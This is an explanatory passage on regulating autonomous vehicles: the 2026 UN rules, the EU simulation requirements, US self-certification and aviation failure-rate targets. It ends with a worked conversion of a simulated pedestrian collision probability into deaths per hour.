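*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Bennett Jones, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted two regulations on automated driving on 24 June 2026. Countries put the first, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, into effect through their own law. The second, a corresponding UN Regulation, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. It will take effect at the end of January 2027, six months after the UN's notification of 30 July, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026).

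The global regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not set a single pass mark, a point the law firm Sidley made about the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

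An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document what each simulation tool covers and its limits. This documentation is more useful to an approver than a general assurance that a simulator is realistic, because it shows which claims need other evidence. But without a pass mark, two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case. The guidance meant to make their decisions consistent was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) was submitted.

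In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on the road. It can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. Developers therefore do not have to present simulation results or meet a failure rate to get federal approval before deployment. The new UN rules could change this, and NHTSA has asked for public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

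In aviation, European and American guidance for large airliners sets a limit of about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't demonstrate such a rate by flying, so they calculate it from the failure rates of components and the redundancy between them. They don't apply the limit to software errors, for which the standard DO-178C prescribes a development process. Developers generally have to qualify a simulation tool before its output can replace one of the checks in that process.

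Machine learning fits that process badly, because no engineer writes the rules that a network learns. A 2024 concept paper by EASA, the European aviation regulator, therefore proposed that developers also define the operating conditions, keep test data separate from training data, and state how well the network's performance will carry over to new data. The paper does not set a failure rate for a network.

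The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe how they selected their scenarios, which tools they used and why those tools are credible, and what the results were. Manufacturers must also include a simulation handbook and state the uncertainty of the results, so an approver can object to a failure probability given without an interval. The vehicle must record which software version was running when a collision occurred, which makes it easier to judge each release separately. An amendment in force since March 2026 added requirements for automated parking, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026).

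The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, considering accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. An autonomous vehicle must also obey traffic rules, so one that passes stopped school buses could be unacceptable even if it has very few crashes.

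A footnote in the 2022 text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may justify a different measure. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night.

To compare a simulation result with this figure, an approver has to convert it into deaths per hour. In the pedestrian example, the collision probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per crossing. Suppose the car meets two crossing pedestrians an hour and one collision in 20 is fatal. The death rate is then

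1.1 × 10⁻⁵ × 2 × 1/20 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is 11 times the indicative figure, without counting any other kind of crash. If the assumptions about pedestrians and injuries are roughly right, an estimate with a 10 per cent error is more than precise enough to reject this car.
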